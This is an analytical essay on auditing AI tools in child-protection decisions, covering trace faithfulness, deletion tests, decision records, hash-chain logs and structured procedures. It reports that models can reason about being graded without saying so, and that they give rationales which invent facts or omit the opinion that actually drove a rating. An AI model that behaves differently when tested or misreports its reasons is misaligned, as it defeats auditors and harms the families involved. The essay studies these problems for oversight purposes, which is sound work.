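Anthropic reports that a significant share of the time, its Mythos 5 model reasons about being graded, and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized". A tool might treat an obviously artificial referral differently from a real one without any sign of this in its trace, so test files should look as much like real ones as possible.

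For an auditor, a trace is mainly a source of leads. If it contains "the ward manager isn't worried, so medium seems right", she has good reason to test whether such remarks influence the tool, but she can't rule out that influence just because a trace doesn't mention it. Suppose remarks like this changed the rating on 30 files out of 100, and the traces acknowledged it for 70% of those files and never for the others. Of the 79 files whose traces acknowledged no influence, 9 would still have a rating that the remark had changed.

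### Checks that do not depend on the trace

Anyone with the file can check whether it contains the facts in the rationale. Entry 4 records that the baby is well, but no entry mentions an agreement to drug treatment, so the model made that up. Software can catch an invented quotation by searching for the exact words, but it usually takes a reader to catch an invented paraphrase like this one. The reader should also notice that the rationale states as fact that the mother's partner has moved out, while entry 3 records only that she said so.

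The reader then has to look for contrary evidence that the rationale omits. In this case, that evidence is entry 5, where the boy's remark suggests that the partner is back. Finding an omission takes longer than following a reference, because it means reading the whole file. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) gives some reason for caution about handing this job to another model, tempting as that would be with several hundred entries. When models assessed rationales for the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases, they often disagreed about the same document, while a human expert's judgements were stable. The test covered only 30 documents, so the evidence is limited.

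Neither check shows what caused the rating, so the auditor has to change the file and run the model again to find out. In this invented test, she runs the model on the original file 40 times and gets a high rating in 8 runs. She then deletes entries and runs the model on each shortened file 40 times.

| Deleted from the file | Runs rated high | Change, in percentage points | Original rationales that cited it |
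|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3: partner has moved out | 10 of 40 | +5 | 38 of 40 |
| Entry 4: baby is well | 9 of 40 | +2.5 | 31 of 40 |
| Entries 3 and 4 together | 11 of 40 | +7.5 | 30 of 40 cited both |
| Entry 5: partner slept at the house | 6 of 40 | −5 | 2 of 40 |
| Entry 6: ward manager's opinion | 30 of 40 | +55 | 0 of 40 |

The ward manager's opinion has by far the largest effect (95% confidence interval about 37 to 73 points), but no rationale cites it. Nearly every rationale cites the partner's departure, but deleting that entry changes little. The interval for the departure's effect is about −13 to 23 points, so it may have some effect, but a smaller one than the manager's opinion.

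For entry 5, the rationales are mostly faithful in leaving out the boy's remark, since it hardly affects the rating. But the remark should affect the rating more. A test of faithfulness alone would not detect this problem, so someone also has to read the file for contrary evidence.

The auditor deletes entries 3 and 4 together because either might be enough on its own to keep the rating at medium. If so, deleting only one would not change the rating, and she might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Without entry 3, the boy's remark no longer contradicts his mother. Luo and colleagues list this kind of dependence as a limitation of their own method, which also works by removing facts. A cleaner test may be to replace "has moved out" with "still lives there" and see whether the rating rises.

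The same 40 rationales show whether the reasons are stable. If the drug treatment appears in only 7 of them, that is a further sign that the claim came from the model, since the file was identical each time. But a stable reason isn't necessarily faithful. For example, the partner's departure appeared in 38 rationales but had little effect on the decision.

Completing the whole table takes 240 runs. At 45 seconds per report, as in the Zurich study, that is three hours of computing. This is reasonable for a disputed decision or a sample of files, but not for every referral.

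### Acting on the stated reason

When several facts each justify a decision, a correct reason can still mislead the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals made under fixed rules, including American rules on food assistance and public housing. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. The model cited only the assets, so if the family had acted on that explanation and reapplied, they would have been refused again because of the home.

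Nearly 18,000 of the explanations gave at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of these, changing what the explanation cited could not have reversed the refusal. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct did no better than chance at finding these faulty explanations, but a strong judge model could find them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The leading commercial models did much better than the small ones, and gave people something useful to act on in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several grounds.

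A mother could have the same experience with a child protection plan. The council tells her the plan continues because her partner lives in the house. She gets him to leave, then learns at the next review that the plan will continue because of the heroin. A reviewer could prevent this by asking, before the first letter goes out, whether the decision would change if her partner moved out.

### Forcing the answer to match the reasons

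Luo and colleagues use deletion both to test the model's answer and to change it. After the model answers and explains itself, a second model deletes every fact that the explanation didn't cite. The first model then answers again from what is left, without seeing the original. An uncited opinion can't affect the new answer if the second model has removed it.

This worked well on questions with planted hints. The correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanations cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B (1 would be a perfect match). The gains were smaller and less certain on questions about social stereotypes. On those questions, Qwen3.5-9B's explanations credited different facts from run to run, so the procedure deleted different things each time and introduced about as many hidden influences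 as it removed.

In safeguarding, the procedure has a more serious drawback. In the invented file, it would delete both the ward manager's opinion and the boy's remark about the partner, because the rationale cited neither. The new rationale would match the rating better, but the model would no longer have the best evidence that the children were in danger. The procedure therefore seems safer as a test for auditors than as a step in live decisions.

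### Social workers rationalise too

Defenders of these tools can reply that people also explain their decisions afterwards, as the Basque professionals did. A social worker who heard the ward manager's opinion might be swayed by it yet sincerely believe she had relied on the partner's departure. If a council accepts her reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more from a model.

The comparison between the social worker and the model holds for the evidence behind a rating. A reviewer can ask either one which entry shows that the partner has left and how to interpret the boy's remark. If there is no good answer, the rating should not stand, whichever of them produced it.

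A social worker's explanation differs from a model's when the reviewer wants to know how the decision came about. The social worker may remember something she never wrote down, such as the boy going quiet when his mother came into the room. Her memory may be wrong or self-serving, but it comes from the visit. If someone asks a model a week later why it rated the family as medium risk, it has no recollection of the earlier run and generates a new explanation from whatever text it receives.

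The social worker also has a duty to the children and a duty to tell the truth, and a court can question her under oath. If she made up the drug treatment, she could lose her job and her right to practise. A model has no duties and can't be penalised in these ways, so a person has to be accountable for what it produces.

In one respect, though, the model is easier to examine than the social worker, who can't forget the ward manager's opinion and assess the family afresh. If an auditor still has the file and the supplier still offers the same version of the model, she can delete that opinion from the input and run the file another 40 times.

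## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

An auditor can rerun a case only if someone kept the model's input. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to write a court report. Afterwards, neither the worker's department nor the privacy regulator could establish what the worker had typed or what ChatGPT had answered.

### The Victorian court report

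*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) in September 2024, describes a case involving a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already removed the child under interim orders, and the worker's report was meant to inform the court's decision about what should happen next. According to OVIC, the worker's report first mentioned a doll that the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that the parents had provided, as a strength of their care.

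The worker's manager signed off the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's odd wording and weak risk assessment and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report and replaced it. The errors did not change any decision about the child. They were noticed mostly because of the style, so the same errors in ordinary departmental English might have been missed.

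The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. Colleagues described demonstrations in which the worker had typed in clients' names. The department could not see the prompt history in the worker's ChatGPT account, and its own logs showed only who had visited the website. The worker then resigned, which limited further questioning. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names, partly because someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and put it back afterwards. That inference is reasonable, but if the department had kept the prompts, it could have checked them directly.

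The department also reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. Senior staff found 100 with possible signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling or gushing praise of parents. They often found it hard to tell ChatGPT use from poor practice, and sometimes disagreed.

Nobody knows how reliable those signs are, so the figure of 100 could result from very different levels of use. Suppose the unit used ChatGPT in 80 cases, and the reviewers caught 60% of them but also wrongly flagged 7% of the other cases. They would flag 98 cases, half of them wrongly. If the unit used it in 160 cases and the reviewers caught 60% with hardly any false alarms, they would also flag about 100.

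Asking staff was no better. Nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the department, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but only ten replied when the chief information officer emailed them for examples of how they used such tools.

OVIC found serious breaches of the state's rules on the accuracy and security of personal information, and ordered six actions. The department had to forbid child protection staff from using tools like ChatGPT, block 15 of them by name, scan for new ones to block, and prevent the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also had to notify OVIC as it completed each step and report four times on how well the measures worked, with the last report in September 2026. The blocks must stay in place until 5 November 2026, and OVIC's page on the investigation lists no amendment or extension.

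If the blocks lapse, OVIC's general guidance will still apply. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells public bodies not to use such tools for decisions or assessments that may have consequences for people. But this guidance is weaker than the order, because the department would commit an offence by ignoring the order. Neither the guidance nor the order stops a worker from typing case details into one of these tools on her own phone, where the department would again have no record.

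### What each field is for

An agency can also give staff an approved tool that keeps their prompts. New Zealand's Department of Corrections lets staff use Microsoft Copilot for work that doesn't involve personal details, and blocks other public AI tools. The Otago Daily Times article *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'* reports that some staff broke the rules by using Copilot for their reports, but that their prompts are "searchable and exportable". Corrections can therefore check what staff typed, which the Victorian department couldn't do.

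A decision record is the stored set of prompts and other inputs, versions, outputs, human edits and approvals for one decision. Each field should contain information that an auditor, a court or the family may later need.

The record needs to include the source documents as they stood when the model ran, because people later correct referrals and add to them. Some tools search a long case history and pass only a few extracts to the model, so the record needs those extracts too. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a police report in the file may assume it affected the answer when the model never received it.

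The record needs to include the exact prompt, since rewording an instruction can change the answer. The prompt may include text the social worker can't see, such as the council's template or the supplier's standing instructions. If the supplier won't disclose its instructions, the record should at least include their version number. The record also needs the model's dated version, not just a product name such as "ChatGPT", and the settings, including the temperature, the maximum answer length and whether the model could search the web.

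The record should include the model's raw output, which is its text before anyone edits it. The Victorian department had only the finished report, so it could not separate ChatGPT's sentences from the worker's changes. The record should also include unused answers. OVIC's 2026 guidance describes a hypothetical teacher who dislikes the tone of a generated email about a pupil, tries again and gets a different opinion of the child. If a model recommends closing a referral in 20% of runs, someone who runs it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one recommendation to close. Recording only that run would make a minority answer look like the model's usual one.

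If the supplier provides a reasoning trace, the record should include it as a source of leads. If the supplier provides only a summary or nothing, the record should make that clear.

The record of the human review needs the edits, the final decision, the approver's name, the times, and the reasons for any departure from the output. It should also include the reviewer's view before she saw the output. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) describes the trial of a Danish tool that scored children's risk from 1 to 10. One social worker rated a 16-year-old at 4, saw the tool's score of 10 and raised the rating to 8. If the initial 4 were not recorded, the social worker and the tool would appear to have reached similar scores independently.

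If supervisors are asked for reasons only when they disagree with the model's output, agreeing is easier, especially at the end of a long shift. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way removes that incentive to agree, but takes some time.

Agencies also have to decide when a record is necessary. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, guidance from Australia's Department of Finance requires staff to disclose AI use that significantly influences a decision, but not routine drafting or summarising that they review and approve. That line is hard to draw in child protection because a judge may later rely on a routine summary of a visit. Recording every use is safer, and software can fill in most of the fields automatically.

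### One referral, filled in

This is a possible record for the nurse's report about the thrown glass.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source documents | Nurse's referral, version 1 (Monday, 14:05); council's threshold guide, 2026 edition |
| Prompt | Template 12 and the full referral, word for word |
| Model version | Supplier's release of 3 June 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, no web search |
| Runs | One, at 14:20 |
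| Raw output | "Section 17 assessment. The injury was to an adult. The children were in another room and none is hurt." |
| Reasoning trace | Not available from the supplier |
| Supervisor's own view before seeing the output | Section 17 assessment (14:35) |
| Human edits | Supervisor deleted "The children were in another room" |
| Decision | Strategy discussion with police and health |
| Reason for departing from the output | Version 2 of the referral (15:10): the baby was in the mother's arms when the glass hit her |
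| Approver | Duty supervisor, by name, at 15:40 |

An auditor who saw only the output and the decision might conclude that the model had overlooked the danger to a baby. She can tell from the record that the model ran 50 minutes before the nurse added that fact. She can also conclude that the model made up the claim about the other room, because version 1 contains nothing about where the children were. The supervisor removed that claim, and nobody kept rerunning the model until it gave a convenient answer.

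The auditor can use the record to investigate further by running version 2 through the same model to see whether the new fact changes the recommendation. The record does not show whether the nurse was right about the baby, or why the model recommended what it did.

Other questions concern the tool rather than one family, such as who approved it and when its instructions changed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log for technical events, such as a new version or prompt template, and for human decisions about the system, including approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a standard control). Each approval or waiver has an owner, a reason and limits on what it covers.

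Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system where an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients with abnormal test results then wait too long for follow-up. Investigators would want to know which version of the assistant and which templates the doctors were using, and how often they accepted a draft almost unchanged. A council would need the same information if visits to children started falling behind schedule after it introduced a transcription tool. As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, such a log shows the order of events but not their causes. If the delays began a week after a template changed, the new template might be the cause, but two social workers could also have left that week.

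### Making changes to the log visible

After a child is hurt, someone might be tempted to alter the record. For example, a supervisor who closed a referral without giving a reason could add one the next morning. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable, though it doesn't prevent it.

The method relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and almost any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

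*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is the hash function. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and the hash is the remainder after dividing (7 × previous hash + entry) by 97. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 35 to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral arrives | 12 | 12 | 12 |
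| Model output | 35 | 22 | 23 |
| Supervisor's approval | 48 | 8 | 15 |

Changing the output changes its hash and the hash of the approval, even though the approval itself is unaltered. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find that they no longer match the stored ones. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so it is easy to find a second text with the same hash. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

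Even with a hash chain, anyone who controls the whole log can change an early entry and recalculate every hash after it, or cut off the last few entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that an organisation can strengthen the log by registering it with an outside timestamping service. Suppose the council sends its latest hash, 8, to such a service on Monday night. If the log's hash for the same entry is 15 on Tuesday, someone has changed the log. Someone could still rewrite Monday afternoon's entries before the hash is sent, so the council should send hashes often. Genuine corrections go in as new entries, with the old ones left in place.

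These measures do not ensure that an entry is true. If the supervisor writes that she read the whole file when she read only half, the chain will preserve her false statement unchanged.

### Replaying a decision and reproducing it

Replaying a decision means going through the stored record in order, from the documents the model received to the supervisor's approval, which does not require the model. Reproducing a decision means running the same input through the same version of the model with the same settings and checking whether the answer is the same.

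Random draws and rounding can change a model's answer between runs, so one rerun that gives a different answer doesn't prove the record wrong. The auditor should run the case many times and count how often the stored answer appears. If the record contains a recommendation for a section 17 assessment and 25 of 40 reruns agree, there is no sign of a problem. If none of the 40 agree, the model probably gives that answer less than about 7% of the time, and the auditor should check whether the model version, the supplier's hidden instructions or the record itself has changed.

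Once a supplier withdraws a hosted model, which runs only on the supplier's computers, nobody outside the company can reproduce its decisions. An auditor can still read the record of a decision and see, for instance, that a ward manager's opinion was in the file and the rating was medium. But she can't remove the opinion and rerun the case to find out whether it affected the rating. Running the case on the replacement model would show how the new version responds, which may be quite different.

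An agency that uses a local model has a copy of its parameters and runs the model on its own computers. At two bytes each, 20 billion parameters take up 40 gigabytes, so storing the copy is cheap even for decades. The agency can also hash the copy to prove that nobody has swapped it, and install software that makes answers repeatable at temperature zero. It needs people to maintain the model and software, and an old model may need some work before it will run on new machines.

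The drawback of local models is their lower quality. The ones an agency can afford to run tend to be smaller than the best commercial models, and in the Zurich study of parents' cooperation the smallest model was the least accurate. Reproducing a wrong answer exactly helps an auditor, but it does not protect the family from the error.

Some agencies use hosted models in a private part of the supplier's cloud. Australia's Attorney-General's Department has set up Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google NotebookLM this way for sensitive government data, and keeps a record of how staff use AI, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. Private hosting gives an agency more control over its data, but doesn't by itself keep an old version of the model running.

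For writing up visits, a hosted model with a complete record seems good enough, because a person can compare the summary with the transcript without rerunning the model. The case for a local model is much stronger if it rates risk or recommends closing referrals, because the only way to test the reasons for its answers is to run it again. A council that still prefers a hosted model should have a contract that guarantees notice before the provider withdraws a version. It could use the notice period to rerun every case then in dispute, with and without the contested facts, and keep the results. No contract is likely to last until a child who is nine now is in her thirties and asks to read her file, so by then going back through the saved record will probably be the only option.

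### Looking across many records

Each record can look reasonable on its own even when the same fault affects all of them. A supervisor who reads one referral about a baby cannot tell that the tool gives babies lower ratings than older children in the same danger.

Complaints are a poor guide to wrong decisions, because a child whose referral the council closed rarely complains. A random sample avoids this problem but may contain few decisions of an important kind, so an auditor can sample each kind separately. Suppose a council closed 9,000 referrals last year and escalated 1,000, and the auditor draws 150 of each. Experienced practitioners reread them and find that 9 of the closures (6%) and 15 of the escalations (10%) were wrong. The estimated error rate across all the council's decisions is about 6.4%, because 90% of them were closures. For closures alone, the 95% confidence interval runs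 from about 3% to 11%, or about 290 to 990 children whose referrals should have stayed open.

Comparing offices can show how people use the tool. If supervisors depart from its output on 2% of referrals in one office and 18% in another, the first office may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or it may get easier cases. Giving both offices the same 30 stored referrals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

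Comparisons between groups of children need care for the same reason, and they also depend on what the council records. If the council has removed details of disability or ethnicity to protect privacy, nobody can check whether the tool treats disabled children or a particular ethnic group differently. Leaving these details out of the prompt doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a postcode or a school's name may indicate them anyway.

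After a model update, the council can rerun a fixed set of old referrals through the new version. The council needs to know how often the old version gave different answers to the same referral, or it will mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. These invented results are for 300 referrals.

| Comparison | Referrals with a different recommendation |
|---|---|
| Old version, first run against second | 12 (4%) |
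| Old version against new version | 33 (11%) |

The new version changes more than the old one did by chance. If 24 of the 33 referrals moved to a lower level of concern and 9 to a higher one, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, and someone who knows the work should then read those 24 referrals before the council accepts the update. The council has to do the repeat runs of the old version while that version is still available, ideally when first adopting it.

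### An outside audit in Denmark

Decision Support, the Danish tool that influenced the 16-year-old's rating, was a statistical formula with nine inputs, not a language model. Two municipalities tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

Hansen and colleagues obtained the formula through a freedom of information request. The data behind it were too sensitive to release, and the developers declined to share their code or performance results. The researchers therefore calculated scores for fictional children. A 17-year-old nobody had ever reported to the authorities scored 8 out of 10. A newborn scored 6, even with a report that the parents misused drugs or alcohol.

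The difference comes from the weight the formula gives to age. Each year adds about 0.011 to the raw score, so 17 years add 0.19, more than the roughly 0.15 added by a report of parental substance misuse. In the invented family, with a single report about the parents' heroin use, the nine-year-old girl scores 9, her six-year-old brother scores 8 and the baby scores 6. The baby scores lowest even though all three live in the same house and the baby is the least able to leave the room or tell someone outside the home.

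Hansen and colleagues call this age discrimination. It probably arose from what the developers chose to predict. They counted a child as maltreated if, within six months of a report, the child went into care, the authorities received a severe new report, or the family got preventive help. Older children are reported more often and go into care more often, while young ones may be unable to say what is happening to them. So the tool may have predicted what the authorities would do next fairly well, but still have been poor at identifying which children were in danger.

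A tool that predicts the authorities' own actions is also hard to evaluate. If a social worker sees a score of 10 and places a child in care because of it, the placement counts as proof that the score was right. A record of what the worker thought before seeing the score would at least let an auditor identify the cases where it may have changed the outcome.

In the trial, the tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect, whereas the social worker's own rating was 9. Under the published formula, even one report within the previous six months would have raised the score to at least 2. The tool therefore may not have counted the report that prompted the assessment, although Hansen and colleagues did count such reports for their made-up children. With a record of the nine numbers the tool used for that child, they could have determined whether it counted the report.

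Plans to trial a newer version stopped after independent lawyers questioned whether testing it on real cases was legal. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build such tools for child protection and found that none reached full use.

Sekara, Thorsen and Sinatra (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that an audit depends on how much access the auditors get to the code, training data and model. Spain's interior ministry declined requests for an audit of VioGén, which estimates the risk of further violence by a partner. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how the Eticas Foundation then carried out its own audit with victims. In Chile, the ministry behind a childhood alert system allowed, or at least faced, an outside audit, but rejected its finding that the system measured poverty rather than safety.

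Auditing a language model from outside would be harder than the audit Hansen and colleagues did, because nobody can work out a child's rating by hand from billions of parameters, even if the supplier publishes them. Auditors would need permission to submit test cases and to see stored records, and a council can most easily insist on both before it signs the contract.

### Whose secrets are in the log

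A complete record creates a second copy of the worst facts about a family that technicians, suppliers and auditors may be able to read. The parents and carer in the Victorian case said they felt anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that the worker had disclosed their details to OpenAI. OVIC also warns that companies may indefinitely keep whatever staff enter into public tools.

A record is the family's best means of challenging a mistake, but it also puts their privacy at risk. The documents should therefore stay in the case file, under the access rules that already apply there, and the log should contain only times, versions, approvals and hashes. Ojewale and colleagues recommend hashes and redacted summaries to protect privacy, with the fuller text under stricter controls. They also suggest logging each release of evidence to auditors. A council should go further and log every time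 anyone opens a record, so that there is evidence if an employee looks up her neighbours.

A hash doesn't hide a short entry. If the log contains the hash of a risk rating, anyone can hash "low", "medium" and "high" and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keep that number with the protected text.

This arrangement also allows deletion in a log that nobody may alter. When the retention period ends, the council can delete the text and its random number but keep the hash, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor will then know, for example, that a prompt existed at 14:20 on Monday, but not what was in it. The council can tighten access later if it proves too loose, but it cannot recover a deleted prompt.

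The council should keep the documents, the output that the supervisor used, her edits and her reasons for as long as it keeps the case file, because they are part of how it reached its decision. It is harder to decide how long to keep the audio recording of a visit. Without it nobody can check what the nine-year-old said, but it is also a recording of a child describing violence at home. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep it until the family and the social worker have had a fair chance to correct the written note, and longer if they dispute the note.

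A model might write "the mother may be lying about the heroin" in its reasoning trace and then drop the idea. Nobody at the council held that opinion, yet a lawyer could quote it against her, or her daughter could find it twenty years later. Deleting traces immediately would prevent this, but a trace may contain the only sign that the ward manager's opinion influenced the rating. The council could keep traces outside the case file, label them as unreviewed machine text, and delete them once the time for complaints and appeals has passed. If the mother challenges the decision, her lawyer should be able to see them.

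## Do standard procedures make the decisions more consistent?

An auditor with complete records can find two similar families whom a council treated differently, but only after the decisions have been made. Agencies try to prevent such differences by making everyone follow the same steps. This has worked less well with people than one might expect. It can work better with models because software can enforce a procedure on every case, but a model that follows the procedure may still give the same wrong answer each time.

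### Checklists and guided judgement

An actuarial checklist gives each item a fixed number of points and sets the risk level from the total, but people may still tick different items for the same family. In an invented example, a family scores one point each for an earlier referral, violence between adults, a carer who misuses drugs and a child under two, and three points mean high risk. The nurse's family has no earlier referrals and scores three for the other items. A social worker who won't tick the drugs box without a test result gives the same family two points, which makes its risk moderate.

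Structured professional judgement prescribes what a worker must consider but leaves the conclusion to her. One example is ORBA, a method for the Dutch centres that receive reports of child abuse. It divides a decision into steps and sets out the information and judgements needed at each, as de Kwaadsteniet, Bartelink and colleagues (2013) explain in *Improved decision making about suspected child maltreatment*. They found that the centres' decision-making was more systematic and transparent in 2010 than in 2005, before ORBA, but that the files often still contained no reasons for decisions.

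Members of the same team later tested whether ORBA improved agreement between workers. They gave the same vignettes to practitioners with and without training in the method. Agreement was low in both groups, except that the trained practitioners reached "fair" agreement (a label that usually means a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.4) on whether maltreatment had occurred. On the questions where the groups differed, the trained group was not always more consistent. The researchers did not assign the training at random, so other differences between the groups could have hidden a real benefit or produced an apparent one.

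A second Dutch instrument, LIRIK, guides workers through signs of danger, risk factors and protective factors. In a test with 12 vignettes, 36 professionals used LIRIK and 43 did not, and agreement about safety and risk was poor to moderate in both groups. The researchers also compared judgements about 370 children with what the files showed six months later. Judgements made with LIRIK predicted harm no better than those made without it. However, the children assessed without LIRIK seemed less safe from the start and more of them went into care, which made the comparison uneven. Still, two of the four researchers had helped to develop LIRIK, so they had little reason to want this result.

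*The Use and Usability of Decision-Making Theory in Child Welfare*, a review of such methods, similarly finds that actuarial methods may be more precise but may ignore facts that matter when choosing help for a family. The best-known American system, Structured Decision Making, uses standard assessments at each main decision from the first report to the child's return home. According to its description at CEBC, a Californian clearinghouse for child welfare programmes, it brings greater consistency "when effectively implemented". That condition means any failure could be blamed on poor implementation.

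A likely reason for the weak results is that most forms list what to consider without specifying how to weigh it. The Basque professionals already considered the same factors but disagreed about what to do when in doubt. Rating separate domains hardly helped the Norwegian workers either. Agencies may also do little to keep the scoring uniform. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reports that in a 2020 Japanese survey, nearly all child protection offices used a risk assessment sheet when deciding whether to remove a child, but only about a tenth of these had any way of limiting differences in how staff filled it in.

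### Definitions in the prompt

The simplest procedure for a model is a fixed prompt that defines its terms. Instead of asking whether a parent "has a drug problem", the prompt might say: "Current drug use means that, in the past 30 days, a professional saw signs of it, a test found it or the person admitted it. Prescribed methadone alone does not count." The definition leaves the model fewer ways to interpret the same fact, and keeping the wording fixed prevents the changes of verdict that Yagubyan saw between two versions of an instruction.

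A mistake in a definition also affects every case it is applied to. A council that copied the prompt from Perron and colleagues would give stable methadone patients the same label as heroin users. Defining "basic life needs" in Poland would end the disagreement between physicians and psychologists, but whoever wrote the definition would be deciding which disabled people get support. A fixed prompt also doesn't remove the randomness in a model's output, or control whether the nurse writes "threw a glass at her" or "was hit by a glass".

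Lee and Park (2026) tried a more general instruction in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*. Before choosing an action, a model had to sort the problem into facts, heuristics (things it inferred or assumed) and emotions (signals of feeling or priority). In the nurse's report, the cut above the mother's eye would be a fact, and "the partner may do it again" would be a heuristic, marked as inferred. Lee and Park tested 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on Korean-language scenarios about students, such as ethical conflicts and sharing resources.

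The sorting made repeated answers more similar in meaning in all 12 comparisons with newer models and in 17 of 19 with older ones. About 45% of the improvement came from having any structure, and the rest came from these particular categories.

In newer models, the flip rate (here the share of pairs in which the action changed between a first and a second turn) fell from 38.5% to 6.9% when the model received its own sorted record from the first turn. The higher rate seems to come from the same format without that record. A model that can read its earlier decision may simply repeat it, so a supervisor who wants a second opinion on a referral would keep the first answer out of the second run.

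Lee and Park also measured how concentrated a model's choices are when the same scenario is repeated, which is closer to what a council needs to know. A score of 1 means the model chose the same action every time. In one experiment the average was 0.65 with the sorting and 0.69 without it. They treat this measure as exploratory because it varied little, but it gives no sign that the choices became more consistent along with the text. They also say they did not assess whether the decisions were good, only whether they were consistent. One of them has applied for patents on parts of the method.

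A side experiment may be their most useful result for safeguarding. When they fixed the sorted facts, inferences and emotions in advance, the models chose the same action almost every time, so most of the variation between turns arose while the models were working out the facts.

### Letting a rule apply the threshold

In an extract-then-rule design, the model only finds facts, and ordinary code makes the decision. The model answers a fixed list of questions about the referral with "yes", "no" or "not stated", and must quote the words that support each yes or no. Software checks that each quotation appears in the referral. A few lines of code then apply the council's threshold to the answers.

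For the nurse's report, the council might use this invented rule:

- If a child is injured, or an adult was violent with a child within reach, hold a strategy discussion.
- Otherwise, if there is violence between adults or a carer currently uses drugs, start a section 17 assessment.
- Otherwise, a supervisor reads the referral before anyone closes it.
- If an answer is "not stated" and could change the outcome, a supervisor rings the person who made the referral.

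The nurse sent her referral at 14:05 and added a sentence about the baby at 15:10.

| Question | Answer at 14:05 | Answer at 15:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a child injured? | No: "children unhurt" | No: "children unhurt" |
| Was an adult violent to another adult? | Yes: "partner threw a glass" | Yes: "partner threw a glass" |
| Was a child within reach? | Not stated | Yes: "baby was in her arms" |
| Does a carer currently use drugs? | Yes: "both show signs of heroin use" | Yes: "both show signs of heroin use" |
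| Result | Ring the nurse | Strategy discussion |

At 14:05, the missing answer matters because "yes" would lead to a strategy discussion and "no" to a section 17 assessment. In this family's decision record, the model had filled the gap by inventing the claim that the children were in another room. Here the model would have to support that claim with a quotation, and the software would find none. Phoning the nurse would then have revealed the fact about the baby sooner than waiting for her to send it.

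The rule is also easy to inspect. The mother's lawyer can read it and dispute the answer on heroin, and the council can test a change before it affects any family. If the council wanted to drop "currently" from the drugs question, it could have the model answer the new question for last year's referrals, apply the amended rule and count the extra assessments.

The code always gives the same result for the same answers, so any remaining variation comes from the model's reading of the referral. If each of four answers matches across two runs 97% of the time, independently, all four match only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Some mismatches don't change the result, because if the child is injured, for example, the rule calls for a strategy discussion whatever the other answers are. But when the result depends on one answer, a single misreading moves the family across the threshold, whereas a social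 worker might have noticed that the rest of the referral was alarming.

This design suits questions that can be answered directly from the referral, such as whether a baby was in the room. Adding the question of whether the mother can protect her children would bring back the difficult judgement as though it were a fact. Even concrete answers need testing, since the model that read the American records often found stimulants in one run and missed them in the other.

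A quotation check can confirm that the nurse wrote "children unhurt", but not that the phrase answers the question or that no later sentence contradicts it. It also can't detect a warning that the model missed and marked as "not stated", though in this design some of those cases go to a supervisor.

### When the form leaves out the danger

Japan tested a tool that received only standard answers. It was meant to help staff at child guidance centres, the local child protection offices, decide whether to take a child into temporary custody, normally for up to two months. The government spent about a billion yen on it, according to Kishimoto and Kudo. The tool was trained on about 5,000 past records. Staff entered 91 items, such as whether the child had an injury, and the tool scored the need for custody and the risk of further abuse from 0 to 100.

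In *On the Use of AI in Child Abuse Cases*, Japan's health ministry (2022) expected the tool to help inexperienced staff in particular. It also listed differences between an AI's judgement and the instincts of veteran staff as a problem to solve.

*Research on the Use of Digital Technology in Child Guidance Centres* (Nomura Research Institute, 2025) reports the results of the test, which took place in autumn 2024. Ten authorities supplied 100 past cases, and staff entered what they had known when they made the original decision. Senior staff at each centre then said whether they agreed with the scores.

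| Senior staff's view of the score | Need for custody | Further abuse |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 | 3 |
| Could not say | 1 | 5 |

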